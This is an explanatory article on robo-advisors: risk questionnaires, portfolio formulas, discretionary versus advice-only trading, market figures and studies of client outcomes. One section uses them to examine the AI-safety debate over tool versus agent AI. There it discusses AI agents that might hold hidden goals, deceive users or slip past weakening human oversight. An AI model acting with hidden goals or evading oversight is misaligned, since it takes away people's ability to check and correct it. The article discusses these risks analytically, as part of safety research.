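# What deployed robo-advisors show about AI that advises and AI that acts

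## What a robo-advisor does and how much authority it holds

A robo-advisor is an online service that uses software to recommend or manage an investment portfolio for a client, with little or no human involvement. The client answers questions about their finances and plans, and the software picks a mix of investments to match. Many services then buy those investments and manage them for years. People use robo-advisors to save for retirement or a house, or to invest money that would otherwise stay in the bank. Human financial advisers do similar work, but they usually charge more, and many turn away clients who have little to invest.

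The first commercial services opened in the United States between about 2008 and 2012, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026). Betterment took its first clients in 2010. Wealthfront, founded in 2008, launched an automated service in 2011. It now has more than 1.3 million clients and $90 billion in assets, according to InvestmentNews' company profile *Wealthfront*. Similar firms started in Europe and Asia over the next few years, and large banks and fund companies built their own versions. Some of the banks later gave theirs up, including Goldman Sachs, which sold its service to Betterment in 2024. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) puts the whole industry at close to two trillion dollars in 2025, citing the data company Statista.

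### From sign-up to the first rebalancing

A client opens an Automated Investing Account, Wealthfront's main product, with $10,000 (the minimum is $500). She fills in a questionnaire about her finances, goals, how long she can leave the money alone and how she feels about losses. The software uses her answers to work out a risk profile, a category or score that determines how much of her money goes into shares and how much into steadier assets such as bonds.

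The robo-advisor matches each risk profile to a ready-made portfolio of exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds many securities, and its shares trade on a stock exchange, so one share of a broad US fund gives the client a small stake in hundreds of businesses. According to its *Client Relationship Summary* (2025), Wealthfront looks for ETFs that are low-cost, trade easily, and closely track their indexes. The client can accept the recommended mix or change the percentages.

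Once she accepts and sends the money, the software buys as many whole ETF shares as fit the target. This account cannot hold part of a share, so some money is usually left over. The software puts it in a money market fund (a low-risk fund of very short-term debt), together with enough cash to cover about six months of fees. The fee is 0.25% a year, or roughly $2.05 a month on $10,000. The ETFs also deduct their own running costs.

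As prices change, her portfolio drifts from its target mix. Suppose the target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and she starts with about $6,000 in share funds and $4,000 in bond funds. Over the next year the share funds gain 20% and the bond funds don't change in value. She now has $7,200 in shares out of $11,200, or about 64%, so a fall in the stock market would cost her more than her agreed plan allows for. Rebalancing means trading to return the portfolio to its target mix. Here the software would sell $480 of the share funds and buy $480 of the bond funds. If she deposited another $800, it could put all of it into bonds and reach 60/40 without selling anything.

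Betterment uses both methods, as its *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* (2026) explains. The software first uses deposits, withdrawals and dividends to bring the portfolio closer to its target weights. If the gap between actual and target weights still exceeds a set tolerance, it sells what the client has too much of. It starts with the trade that closes the gap fastest, and among equally effective trades it generally chooses the one with the smallest tax cost. Betterment has also tuned the software to avoid frequent small trades, and it does not rebalance by selling in accounts below a minimum balance.

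In an ordinary account, selling an investment at a profit creates a taxable gain. Tax-loss harvesting means deliberately selling at a loss to offset such gains. If a bond fund that cost $4,000 falls to $3,400, the software can sell it, record a $600 loss for the client to set against gains elsewhere, and put the $3,400 into a different fund that behaves much the same. US tax law disallows the loss if the investor buys back the same or nearly the same security within 30 days (a wash sale), so Betterment tries to pair each type of asset with a second, similar fund. If the repurchase happens inside the client's retirement account, she loses the deduction for good. Part of the tax saving is only a delay, because the replacement fund has a lower purchase price and will show a larger gain later.

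By the first rebalancing, the software may have placed a dozen or more trades without any decision from the client since they accepted the terms and sent the money.

### Who takes the last step before a trade

Lambrecht and colleagues point out that some robo-advisors suggest a portfolio while others put it in place automatically. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the client ignored every message for a year.

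An advice-only service recommends investments and leaves every decision to the client, so nothing happens unless the client acts. Wealthfront's Stock Investing Account is close to this. Under Wealthfront's *Stock Investing Client Agreement* (2024), when a client asks to buy a particular share, the firm compares the trade with her investment profile, but she can go ahead even if the two do not fit. The firm may also recommend trades, but it will not execute them until she consents. After that, it chooses only the details, such as the exact time, price and number of shares. The firm delivers its recommendations on its website and in its app and has no duty to telephone her about them, so a client who never looks gets no benefit from the advice.

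With execution by default, the software carries out its recommendation unless the client overrides it. Wealthfront's Automated Savings feature handles spare cash this way. The client chooses an account for the software to monitor and sets a maximum balance. When the balance exceeds that maximum by at least $100, the software schedules a transfer of the excess to a savings or investment account of her choice and emails her. She has at least 24 hours to cancel, and if she doesn't, the software moves the money.

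Betterment applies a looser version to the portfolio itself through its auto-adjust feature, which shifts a client from stocks towards bonds as the date of her goal approaches. For a retirement goal, the recommended stock allocation falls from 90% when retirement is 20 or more years away to 56% at retirement age. Betterment switches the feature on automatically when a client accepts its recommended mix and off when she picks a different one. She can turn it off at any time, but she gets no window to cancel each trade before it happens. In workplace retirement plans, Betterment may invest an employee's money even if she has never accepted a recommendation. If her employer leaves the choice of investments to Betterment and she selects nothing, her contributions go into a standard portfolio that adjusts with her age.

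Under discretionary management, the client authorises the provider to trade without asking her to approve each trade. The Automated Investing Account described above works this way, and Betterment asks its clients for the same authority. Betterment's *Form CRS Conversation Starters* contrasts this with an ordinary brokerage account, where a broker may recommend an investment but the customer makes the final decision. In a discretionary account, the software places the trades within rules that the firm's investment staff write and oversee. The client can still change the plan by answering the questionnaire again, altering the target mix or, in some cases, forbidding particular shares, and she can take her money out.

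The boundary between a default and full discretion is blurred in practice, since auto-adjust operates inside accounts where Betterment already has discretion. The boundary between discretionary and advice-only services is much clearer, and most of the business is discretionary. Wealthfront's May 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists 618,466 discretionary accounts holding $46.0 billion and 69,027 non-discretionary accounts holding $1.7 billion, excluding cash accounts. So about nine in ten of these accounts, and 96% of the money, belong to clients who let a company that the public knows as an advisor trade for them without approving each trade. The word "robo-advice" in a research paper or news story will often mean automated trading, so it is worth checking whether a given finding concerns trading or advice.

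### The argument over tools and agents

People who work on AI safety have argued about the same boundary between advising and acting in far more powerful systems. In a 2012 critique of a research institute that hoped to design a safe superhuman AI, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for limiting AI to advice. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it.

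Karnofsky called such a system a tool. He distinguished it from an agent by describing two programs, which Gwern Branwen quotes in a later reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a body of data. The tool then presents that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software. He expected the same of very capable AI, which could therefore stop after presenting the action and be much safer, while remaining extremely useful.

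A robo-advisor fits this scheme unusually well. D is market data and the client's answers, P is something like expected return adjusted for her risk tolerance, and A is a list of trades. A firm could run the same calculation for two clients, then show the list to one and execute the trades for the other.

Karnofsky's case has two supports, and either can hold without the other. The person can look at the recommended action, A, and refuse it, and the software has no motive to deceive. A route planner, for example, gains nothing by tricking the driver. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies mostly on the lack of motive. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which would combine a model of the world that generates explanations for data with a component that answers questions in probabilities. Training would reward good explanations and never the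 pursuit of a goal in the world. The system would be used to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose and block the harmful ones, and eventually to help build more capable AI safely. By this argument, even a user who accepted every answer without reading it would have an adviser with no reason to deceive them.

LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads this research, has since published a mathematical version of the argument, summarised in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Under stated assumptions, the training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor.

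Branwen replies that people will not stay with tools, partly for economic reasons. A person in the loop slows everything down and accounts for a larger share of the delay as the machine improves. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for a decision, improving the rest of the process can at most double the overall speed. The overseer will also become less alert, because the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Branwen draws one example from investing, where people want excellent stock tips only as a way to make money. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that an agent, which can choose which data to gather and how long to think, will learn better than a system that cannot. An agent can always fall back on giving advice, so in principle it need never do worse than a tool. Branwen allows that regulation and the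 fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure toward agents to persist.

The commercial half of the reply still holds up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that today's laboratories build agents because users want them and the business case is good. Bengio conceded in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that the world is demanding agents. He also said that an honest predictor can be turned into an agent with little extra work. A developer can ask the predictor how likely a given action is to both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. His group is now trying to build agents of this kind that keep the predictor's guarantees. If the conversion is that easy, the developer has to keep deciding to leave out Karnofsky's second step,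 since anyone with access to the predictor can add it back.

In Singapore, advisers once needed a client's approval for every transaction when rebalancing her portfolio. In 2017 the country's financial regulator proposed abolishing that requirement, arguing that the risks of rebalancing could be handled without it (Conventus Law, 2017). Its final guidelines let digital advisers pass clients' orders to brokers and rebalance portfolios of funds without an additional licence, according to Private Banker International. Branwen's point about speed can hardly explain this change, since a retirement portfolio loses very little by waiting a week for its owner's approval. The more likely problem is that the owner doesn't answer and the portfolio drifts for months or years. If people are drawn to automated investing because it spares them attention, the pressure to let advisers act will be strong even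 where speed doesn't matter.

### What robo-advisors could and could not tell us

Robo-advisors can provide the most direct evidence on one part of the dispute, which is how well the person serves as a check on the software. Firms record what the software recommended, what the client did and when she logged in. If clients examine the advice and reject the poor parts, their right to decide protects them. If they accept nearly everything or never respond, an advice-only service protects them less than Karnofsky's scheme implies, and when they don't respond, good advice also goes unused.

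Market shares are weaker evidence of what clients prefer. Nine in ten Wealthfront accounts are discretionary, but that share also reflects what the company chose to build and promote.

Advice and action are hard to compare because clients choose their service. Someone who hands over an account probably differs from someone who wants to approve each trade, so a difference in their results could come from the clients rather than the service. Lambrecht and colleagues add that field studies usually cover one firm's software, mostly the kind that carries out its own recommendations, and that how the software works is often secret. They therefore ran an experiment, inviting 1,000 people in the UK and assigning them to invest over ten weeks with no help, with recommendations from an algorithm, or with the same algorithm carrying out its recommendations unless the investor overruled it. Investors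 in the two algorithm groups were equally free to refuse, so a gap between those groups shows the effect of changing what happens when the investor does nothing.

Even this experiment leaves out bad recommendations, the case that the safety argument is about and the one where Karnofsky's human check is useful. The algorithm knew the assets and had a measure of each investor's attitude to risk, so, as the researchers note, anyone who followed it was making optimal decisions by construction. An investor who overruled it could only do worse by that benchmark. Evidence on bad recommendations has to come from elsewhere, from questionnaires that misjudge the client, portfolios that the provider profits from, and errors in the code. The provider's profit also complicates the argument from motive, because a company decided what P should be, even though the rebalancing software has no motives of its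 own.

Robo-advisors provide almost no evidence about hidden goals in AI. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an agent less dangerous, including confining its knowledge to one field and restricting its actions. A discretionary robo-advisor already has both limits, since its knowledge is confined to portfolios and it can do little except buy and sell a short list of funds. A clean record would therefore show that a narrow, supervised agent can be safe, which few people in this dispute would deny. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes newer AI trading agents that devise strategies and execute trades under varying human oversight. Those that run on language models are a different kind of software. Evidence about how robo-advisor clients behave, such as how soon they stop checking, probably applies to these agents too, but evidence about the software applies much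 less because nobody trained rebalancing programs to win a user's approval.

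## How a questionnaire becomes a portfolio

The software chooses a portfolio based on how much risk the client should take, which it determines mostly from her answers to a questionnaire. Regulators in the United States and Europe require firms to collect this information, but European rules let each firm write its own questions, as Bianchi and Brière explain in *Robo-Advising* (2021).

Most questionnaires mix risk capacity and risk tolerance, though a client can be high in one and low in the other. Risk capacity is the size of loss her finances can bear, which a firm can estimate from her income, her debts and the date she needs the money. Risk tolerance is how she feels about losses. Many services measure it by asking her to rate herself, although two clients with the same tolerance may rate themselves 7 and 5 out of 10.

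### From answers to a score

*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with a Chinese service and prints all 11 questions on the company's form. They cover topics such as income, debts, investing experience and how long the client plans to invest. Each answer earns points, and the total, between 18 and 89, puts her in one of five categories from C1 (the most cautious) to C5. The bands are very uneven. C1 covers only totals of 18 and 19, while C4 runs from 39 to 68 and C5 from 69 to 89. If she says she prefers a 4% return with no loss of principal, the software caps her total at 19, which puts her in C1 regardless of her other ten answers.

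All but 260 of the 7,141 clients in the trial fell into two of the five categories, C4 and C5. The average score was 67, just below the line between them. The category limits which products a client can buy and steers her towards one of three managed strategies. The target holding of shares is 24% in the most cautious strategy and 47% in the least cautious.

Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, describe a French service with finer steps. Its questionnaire covers similar ground, and the software weights the answers to produce a score from 2 to 10. The scoring is non-linear, so a small change in one answer may move the result a lot or hardly at all. The designers can follow every step, but the client normally sees only the final score. (The researchers tested whether an explanation makes clients likelier to accept it.) For the firm's main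 savings plan, each score has a fixed portfolio:

| Risk profile | Capital-protected funds | Bond funds | Stock funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If stock prices fell by 30% and nothing else changed, a client in profile 2 would lose 4.5% of her money and a client in profile 10 would lose 30%. The effect of a one-step error varies, since moving from 2 to 3 adds five percentage points of stocks and moving from 9 to 10 adds twenty. Moving from 5 to 6 changes the share of stocks by an ordinary amount but also removes the last of the capital-protected funds. Before signing, the client can compare her recommended profile with the others and pick a different one.

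### The formula for the share in stocks

Some services look up the portfolio in a fixed table like this one, and others calculate it. Bianchi and Brière cite a 2018 survey of 219 robo-advisors in which 40% used some version of mean-variance optimisation, 27% used sample portfolios on a preset grid and 14% used constant weights. Mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is a method for finding the portfolio with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. Risk here is the variance of returns, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

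The simplest case has one risky fund and one safe asset. Call the fund's expected return μ, its variance σ², the safe rate r and the share of money in the fund w. The client's risk aversion, γ, is a number that says how much she dislikes variance. The software then picks the w that makes this quantity as large as possible:

r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

The first two terms are the portfolio's expected return, and the last is a penalty for risk. Each extra dollar in the fund adds the same expected return as the one before, but the penalty grows with the square of w, so at some point another dollar stops being worth it. That point is:

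w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Suppose the fund's expected return is 8%, the safe rate is 2%, and the fund's returns have a standard deviation of 20%, or a variance of 0.04. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, the share invested in the fund is 0.06 / (3 × 0.04), or 50%. If her risk aversion is mismeasured as 2.5, the share rises to 60%, and at 2 it rises to 75%. Overestimating her risk aversion by 1 has a smaller effect than underestimating it by 1, since a score of 4 lowers the share to 37.5%. Because risk aversion is in the denominator, the same error distorts the portfolio most for clients with a high tolerance for risk.

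Putting the wrong share back into the first expression gives her loss from the mistake in percent per year. If she holds 60% instead of 50%, she loses the equivalent of a trivial 0.06% a year. At 75% the loss is about 0.38% a year, more than Wealthfront's fee. At 100% it is 1.5% a year, and she would do just as well with all her money in the safe asset. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a questionnaire that is slightly off does little harm, but one that gives a cautious client a bold client's portfolio does a good deal.

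The firm also has to estimate the fund's return. If it expects 6% instead of 8%, the same client gets 33% in stocks, as she would if her risk aversion were 4.5 instead of 3. Two firms could therefore measure her risk aversion perfectly and still recommend different portfolios.

The calculation becomes less stable when there are many funds to choose from. *Robo Advising and Investor Profiling* (Gaspar and Oliveira, 2023; published in *FinTech* in 2024) works out the best mix of 15 funds for different levels of risk aversion, using five years of past returns as the forecast. At a risk aversion of 2, the optimiser puts 77% into a single fund of large US growth companies. At 3, it drops that fund and puts half the money into a fund of newly listed companies, although the expected returns of the two mixes are fairly close, at 16.1% and 14.6%. The optimiser is responding to small differences in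 the forecasts that are probably mostly noise. A fixed table like the French one is cruder, but it can't change suddenly in this way.

### Same client, different portfolios

In 2015 the research firm Cerulli Associates tried seven services with a 27-year-old saving for retirement, and the recommended share of stocks ranged from 51% to 90%. This range suggests that the questionnaires measure different things or that the firms use different forecasts. Tertilt and Scholz (2018) examined the questionnaires and found no common standard for judging risk preferences, and some of the questions had no effect on the result. In *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a digest of their study for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Ross (2019) noted that the services tend to ask fewer questions and that their methods can be simplistic.

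A larger comparison came from Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*. In 2019 they filled in the questionnaires of 53 services, 25 in the United States and 28 in Germany, as three invented clients. All three were 48-year-old men in logistics with the same income, and they differed mainly in their attitude to risk. The 159 resulting portfolios did follow that attitude on average:

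| Invented client | Average in stocks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |

The ranges are wide. For the client in the worked example, whose best stock share was 50%, holding 14% in stocks would cost about 0.8% a year and holding 100% would cost 1.5%. Client type alone explained about 28% of the variation in stock holdings. Adding the service's country and the make-up of its fund menu raised this to 58%. Services with more stock funds on the menu recommended more stocks, and the link was strongest for the conservative client, who had the most to lose from holding extra stocks. A menu may reflect what the provider knows, what it believes or what earns it money, and these data can't separate the three.

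Some of the spread may come from inconsistent answers given by the invented clients, who were saving for retirement at 48 but gave a horizon of three to five years. A service that relied on the horizon would hold few stocks, while one that relied on the retirement goal could reasonably hold many. Real clients give inconsistent answers too, so the test is fair, but services would probably disagree less about a clearer case.

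Gaspar and Oliveira also examined three portfolios that the US platform Riskalyze produced in March 2017. The one for aggressive investors was about as volatile as their best portfolio for a risk aversion of 3, and the moderate one matched their best portfolio for a risk aversion of 6. They concluded that the service was extremely conservative. This conclusion depends on their view that realistic values of risk aversion lie between 0 and 3. Three portfolios from one platform on one day are also weak evidence about an industry.

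The complaint that questionnaires are too short is less true than it was. *Analysis of Investor Profiling and Portfolio Recommendations by Robo-Advisors in Germany* (2025) covers 45 services in mid-2024. They asked 687 questions in total, or about 15 each, and both the questionnaires and the portfolios were longer and more complicated than in earlier research. The 405 portfolios fell into eleven typical risk profiles, from 0% to 100% in stocks in steps of ten percentage points. The study still describes a fragmented market in which firms have no common method of profiling investors. Some of the added length has little to do with risk, since preferences about sustainable investing are now among the four largest groups of questions.

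Banks that use human advisers have had the same trouble. In a 2010 study that Bianchi and Brière describe, 100 potential investors filled in three banks' questionnaires, and only 23 got a consistent profile from all three. Human advisers may be even less sensitive to the client. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, cite Canadian evidence that an adviser's preferences explain more of a client's portfolio than the client's risk tolerance, age and investment horizon do. A robo-advisor at least applies the same built-in preferences to every client, and a firm can correct them in one place.

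### Answer order and default risk levels

An audit with invented clients doesn't test whether real people's answers are stable. Yan and colleagues tested this by changing only the order of the options. Their first test was a 2020 survey of more than 3,000 members of a US association of individual investors, most of them with over 20 years' experience. One question asked how much of a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate losing in a year. The largest option was a 40% loss, which 28% chose when it was listed last and 39% chose when it was listed first. Order had almost no effect on answers to factual questions, such as age and education, so many people seem to have no settled answer to the question about losses.

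The trial at the Chinese service, which began in October 2024, repeated the test with money at stake. Half the clients saw the most cautious option first, and the other half saw the boldest first. Putting the boldest first raised the average score by only 3.35 points on a scale that runs to 89, but it raised the share of clients in C5 from 48% to 57% because so many score near the cutoff of 69.

Among clients who bought into the managed strategies, those who saw the bold options first put about 3,280 yuan more into the aggressive one, roughly 12% of the average purchase. This result is less certain than the effect on scores because it is barely statistically significant and compares only people who chose to invest, a choice that the order of the options also affected. Clients who saw the bold options first were 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a managed strategy at all. Yan and colleagues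 suspect that some of them found the suggested strategy too risky and declined it. If so, these clients did act as a check on a bad recommendation, but they gave up the whole service when they could have corrected their profile.

Existing clients' average score rose from about 50 before the trial to 68 afterwards, an increase several times the size of the order effect. It is unclear how much of this increase reflects a real change in what they wanted. Clients have a reason to aim for a high score, because anyone in C4 who wants to buy a C5 product has to retake the questionnaire and come out as C5, and their new score then partly reflects what they want to buy.

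Yan and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the order effect: ask about risk twice, once with the boldest answer at the top and once with it at the bottom, and average the two responses.

A default risk level avoids the question. Bräuer (2021) reports on clients who stay at a default of 50% in equities. With the numbers used above, that default is exactly right for a client with a risk aversion of 3. It costs a bolder client with a risk aversion of 2 about 0.25% a year, and a cautious client with a risk aversion of 6 about 0.75%, so a middling default is less neutral than it looks. The firm also can't tell whether a client at 50% agreed with the default or never thought about it.

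### Asking a language model instead

People can now skip the questionnaire and ask a chatbot for a portfolio. *Biased echoes*, a study from June 2025, tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers varied the investor's stated appetite for risk (low, medium or high) and age (15, 30 or 50), and collected about 270 portfolios. They scored each portfolio on five kinds of risk: concentration in one region, concentration in a few sectors, chasing recent trends, reliance on actively managed investments, and total costs. The chatbots' advice increased all five.

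The investor's stated appetite for risk had by far the largest statistical effect on the models' portfolios, and age had a much smaller one. The problems were in things the investor had not mentioned and probably would not think to mention, such as how much of the money went into one country. A conventional robo-advisor avoids most of these problems because its staff choose a short list of broad, cheap funds before any client arrives. All three companies have released newer models since the study, and these may well do better.

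### What the score leaves out

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what the people it serves want. Designers can rarely specify that in full, so they give the system a measurable proxy that they expect to track it. Around 2011, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks. Gamba and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or just compulsion, and they treat the choice of such targets and of default settings as something users should be able to contest.

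A robo-advisor uses a risk score as its proxy for the client, and the score leaves out much of her financial situation. Services rarely take account of savings held elsewhere, according to Bianchi and Brière, although some now link to clients' other accounts. Suppose a client has $10,000 with the service and her other $90,000 in a bank deposit. A portfolio with 50% in stocks looks balanced, but it puts only 5% of her wealth in the stock market. In theory, the best portfolio also depends on her future earnings and her exposure to house prices, so without all this information the software can choose the wrong portfolio even if its calculations are correct.

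This failure is milder than the one people fear from a system that pursues a proxy hard. A video recommender that maximises watch time, for example, can learn to change what people watch. The portfolio software takes the risk score as fixed and cannot push the client towards answers that are easier to satisfy, although the firm that writes the questions can, as the trial of answer order shows. The client may still get a portfolio that fits her badly and not notice. She can see that half her money is in stocks, but judging whether half is right for her takes the knowledge she came to the service for.

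Bianchi and Brière argue for caution about collecting more data to fit each client more closely. A highly personal portfolio depends on many characteristics that firms measure badly, and an optimiser can respond too strongly to an extreme reading of any one. Complicated models are also harder to explain, especially to inexperienced investors, and easy access for these investors was one of the main promises of automated advice. They mention other economists' argument that pension design, like aircraft design, needs some standardisation for safety. The cost of error calculated earlier supports them up to a point. If small errors cost investors little and large ones cost them a lot, a coarse table that gives everyone a roughly suitable portfolio may be better than a more detailed system that occasionally gives someone a very unsuitable one.

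A short, fixed form is also easy to inspect. The Chinese questionnaire has 11 questions with between two and five options each, so there are 3.84 million possible sets of answers. A supervisor with access to the scoring rules could run them all in minutes, list the questions that never change the result, and find where one answer moves a client from the safest category to a much riskier one. Nobody can do this for an open conversation with a language model, because the client may say anything and the same words may produce a different portfolio the next day. But even a complete check of the scoring rules would have missed the order effect, which comes from how people read the form. Yan and colleagues needed thousands of real clients to find it, and a company willing to show half of them a different version.

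## Who uses robo-advisors and what they gain

Company filings give the firmest figures on how many people use these services. Wealthfront (2026) reported $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April, up 19% in a year. *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the total passed $100 billion in August. Betterment's filing with the SEC lists $69.5 billion in 1.34 million accounts, an average of about $52,000 per account.

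Much of Wealthfront's total has little to do with automated investing. Its investing accounts hold $47.7 billion, roughly half the money on the platform. Most of the rest is in cash accounts that clients use like savings accounts. At least 600,000 of its 1.3 million clients have no investing account.

### Why the market totals disagree

Some of the biggest providers are fund and brokerage companies whose robo-advisor figures are harder to isolate. According to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM*, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services held $212 billion at the end of 2020, more than Wealthfront and Betterment hold together in 2026. It is a hybrid service that combines automated management with access to a human adviser, so a count of purely automated services would leave it out. Schwab's filings don't separate the money in its robo-advisor, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, from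 the rest of what the firm manages, so anyone adding up the market has to estimate that amount.

Morningstar (2025), an investment research firm, estimated that US digital advice services managed $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024. The Wealth Advisor, a trade site, quotes a total of more than $1 trillion from Condor Capital. Condor is also one of the two sources for Morningstar's range, so the gap presumably comes from the date or from what each total includes. Statista puts the worldwide total at close to $2 trillion. MarketPublishers, which sells market research, gives a global "market size" of only $3.1 billion for 2025. That is probably annual revenue rather than assets, because Betterment alone manages more than twenty times as much.

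Definitions affect rankings too. Betterment calls itself the largest independent digital adviser. Its *How the "largest independent digital financial advisor" is determined* defines independent firms as those that do not create the funds they distribute, which rules out Vanguard and Schwab.

Robo-advisors hold a small share of Americans' investments by any of these counts. Morningstar compares its range with a US retail market of $36.8 trillion, which puts digital advice at about 2%. ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported Morningstar's earlier estimate as $740 billion out of $31.4 trillion in early 2022, or about 2.4%. The 2024 comparison is rough because that retail market includes only investors with between $100,000 and $5 million, and many robo-advisor clients have less. Even so, robo-advisors' share seems not to have grown, though the industry once expected to displace human advisers.

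### Why so many firms closed or sold

Small accounts at very low fees are hard to make profitable, even when software does most of the work. A 0.25% fee on a $10,000 account brings in $25 a year, which a few customer service calls could use up. A commentator made this point in InvestmentNews' *BlackRock closes FutureAdvisor's retail business, moves clients to Ritholtz Wealth*, when BlackRock gave up the retail business of the robo-advisor it had bought eight years earlier.

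J.P. Morgan shut its robo-advisor in December 2023 because of weak demand, according to Morningstar. UBS later decided to close its own, Advice Advantage. *UBS to Close Robo-Advisor, Joining Big Banks' Retreat From Digital Advice*, in Barron's, notes that large banks have cited trouble making a profit. The UBS service had passed $1 billion in assets by early 2022, according to Fintech News Switzerland. At its 0.75% fee, $1 billion would earn about $7.5 million a year before costs, very little for a global bank. UBS also had a new chief executive, who preferred to concentrate on wealthier Americans.

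Other firms described their exits as a change of focus. Ellevest, which sold its automated accounts to Betterment in 2025, said it was expanding its wealth management and planning business and that Betterment had features its digital clients wanted, such as joint accounts (chief executive quoted in The Wealth Advisor). Schwab announced in December 2025 that it would end Intelligent Portfolios Premium, its hybrid service, which charged $300 at the start and then $30 a month. Schwab said clients now had other ways to get financial planning from the firm (InvestmentNews, *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo*, 2025). The basic service, which has no advisory fee and a $5,000 minimum, continues. InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026) instead treated the closure as a sign that cheap advice is hard to sell to moderately wealthy people.

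Large firms can afford small accounts if they earn money from those clients in other ways or expect them to become richer. Fidelity charges no advisory fee on the first $25,000, and Vanguard has cut its minimum from $3,000 to $100. A company without other business has to charge the client directly. Acorns, an app for small savers, charges at least $3 a month, which Morningstar calculates is 2.5% a year on the average Acorns account of $1,425. That is more than the 1% a human adviser typically charges, although few human advisers would take accounts that small.

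### Who joins and what changes in their portfolios

A minimum balance can exclude people regardless of how they feel about software. *Helping or Hindering?*, by Schulz, Tuschke and Ilgen, studies a large German bank where clients needed €250,000 to get a human adviser's active help with their portfolios, but only €5,000 to use the robo-advisor.

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied what happened when the US service Wealthfront lowered this barrier in 2015 by cutting its minimum from $5,000 to $500. Middle-class investors then joined in greater numbers, which shows that at least some of them had already been willing to use an algorithm. The poorest households did not join in greater numbers, and a household without $500 to spare has no use for a portfolio manager of any kind. Using a model of household investing, the researchers estimated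 that the newcomers gained a moderate benefit.

Two other studies followed existing investors who took up automated help. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examined a portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in 2015. The tool recommended trades to improve the mix of shares a client held. Clients who had owned only a few shares ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Those who were already well diversified traded more and gained little.

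Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-Advising*, studied Americans in the mid-2010s who had managed their own money at Vanguard before joining its hybrid service. After joining, these investors replaced individual shares and actively managed funds with cheap index funds and held more foreign investments. Their returns improved relative to the risk they took, mostly because the risk fell. In the 2020 version of the study, the largest gains went to inexperienced investors and to those who had held a lot of cash or traded heavily. Because the service included human advisers, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

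The arithmetic of diversification explains why the gains are so uneven. Suppose every share has a standard deviation of 40% a year and any two shares have a correlation of 0.25. An equal mix of *n* shares then has a variance of:

0.16 × (0.25 + 0.75/*n*)

The standard deviation of a portfolio's returns is about 32% with two stocks, 22% with fifteen and 21% with twenty, so an investor who already owns fifteen gains little by moving to twenty. A robo-advisor helps most when an investor has made an obvious mistake, such as owning only two stocks. For someone who already owns a broad index fund, the same portfolio may be worth less than its fee.

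Neither the Indian nor the American study randomly assigned people to use a robo-advisor, so some of the change could reflect clients' decisions to take their finances more seriously. That can't explain all of the shift from a few shares to index funds, because the shift is such a direct result of the service. Improvements in returns over a few years are weaker evidence, because they depend on which investments happened to do well.

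### An experiment on the right to override

Most people who could use a robo-advisor don't, and one possible reason is that they don't want to give up control. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) tested this in Italy in the summer of 2020. The 409 people who completed the experiment were mostly students at the University of Pisa. They traded three invented stocks three times a day for three weeks. Each person traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose between the two for the third. The algorithm was free, and each person's payment depended on the value of their portfolio at the end of one randomly chosen week.

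The researchers built the market so that they knew the best strategy. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising each round, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. After each round, it had an 80% chance of staying in the same state. A stock that had just risen was therefore more likely to rise again, and a good trader would usually keep winners and sell losers. Many real investors do the opposite, which economists call the disposition effect.

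Participants got one of two algorithms. The active one estimated the probability that each stock was in a good state and bought or sold accordingly. The passive one made no trades, which still protected people from making bad ones. Only half the participants could override the algorithm's decisions. The trading score below runs from −1, for always doing the opposite of the best strategy, to +1, for always following it. It comes from the first week, when some people had an algorithm and others traded alone.

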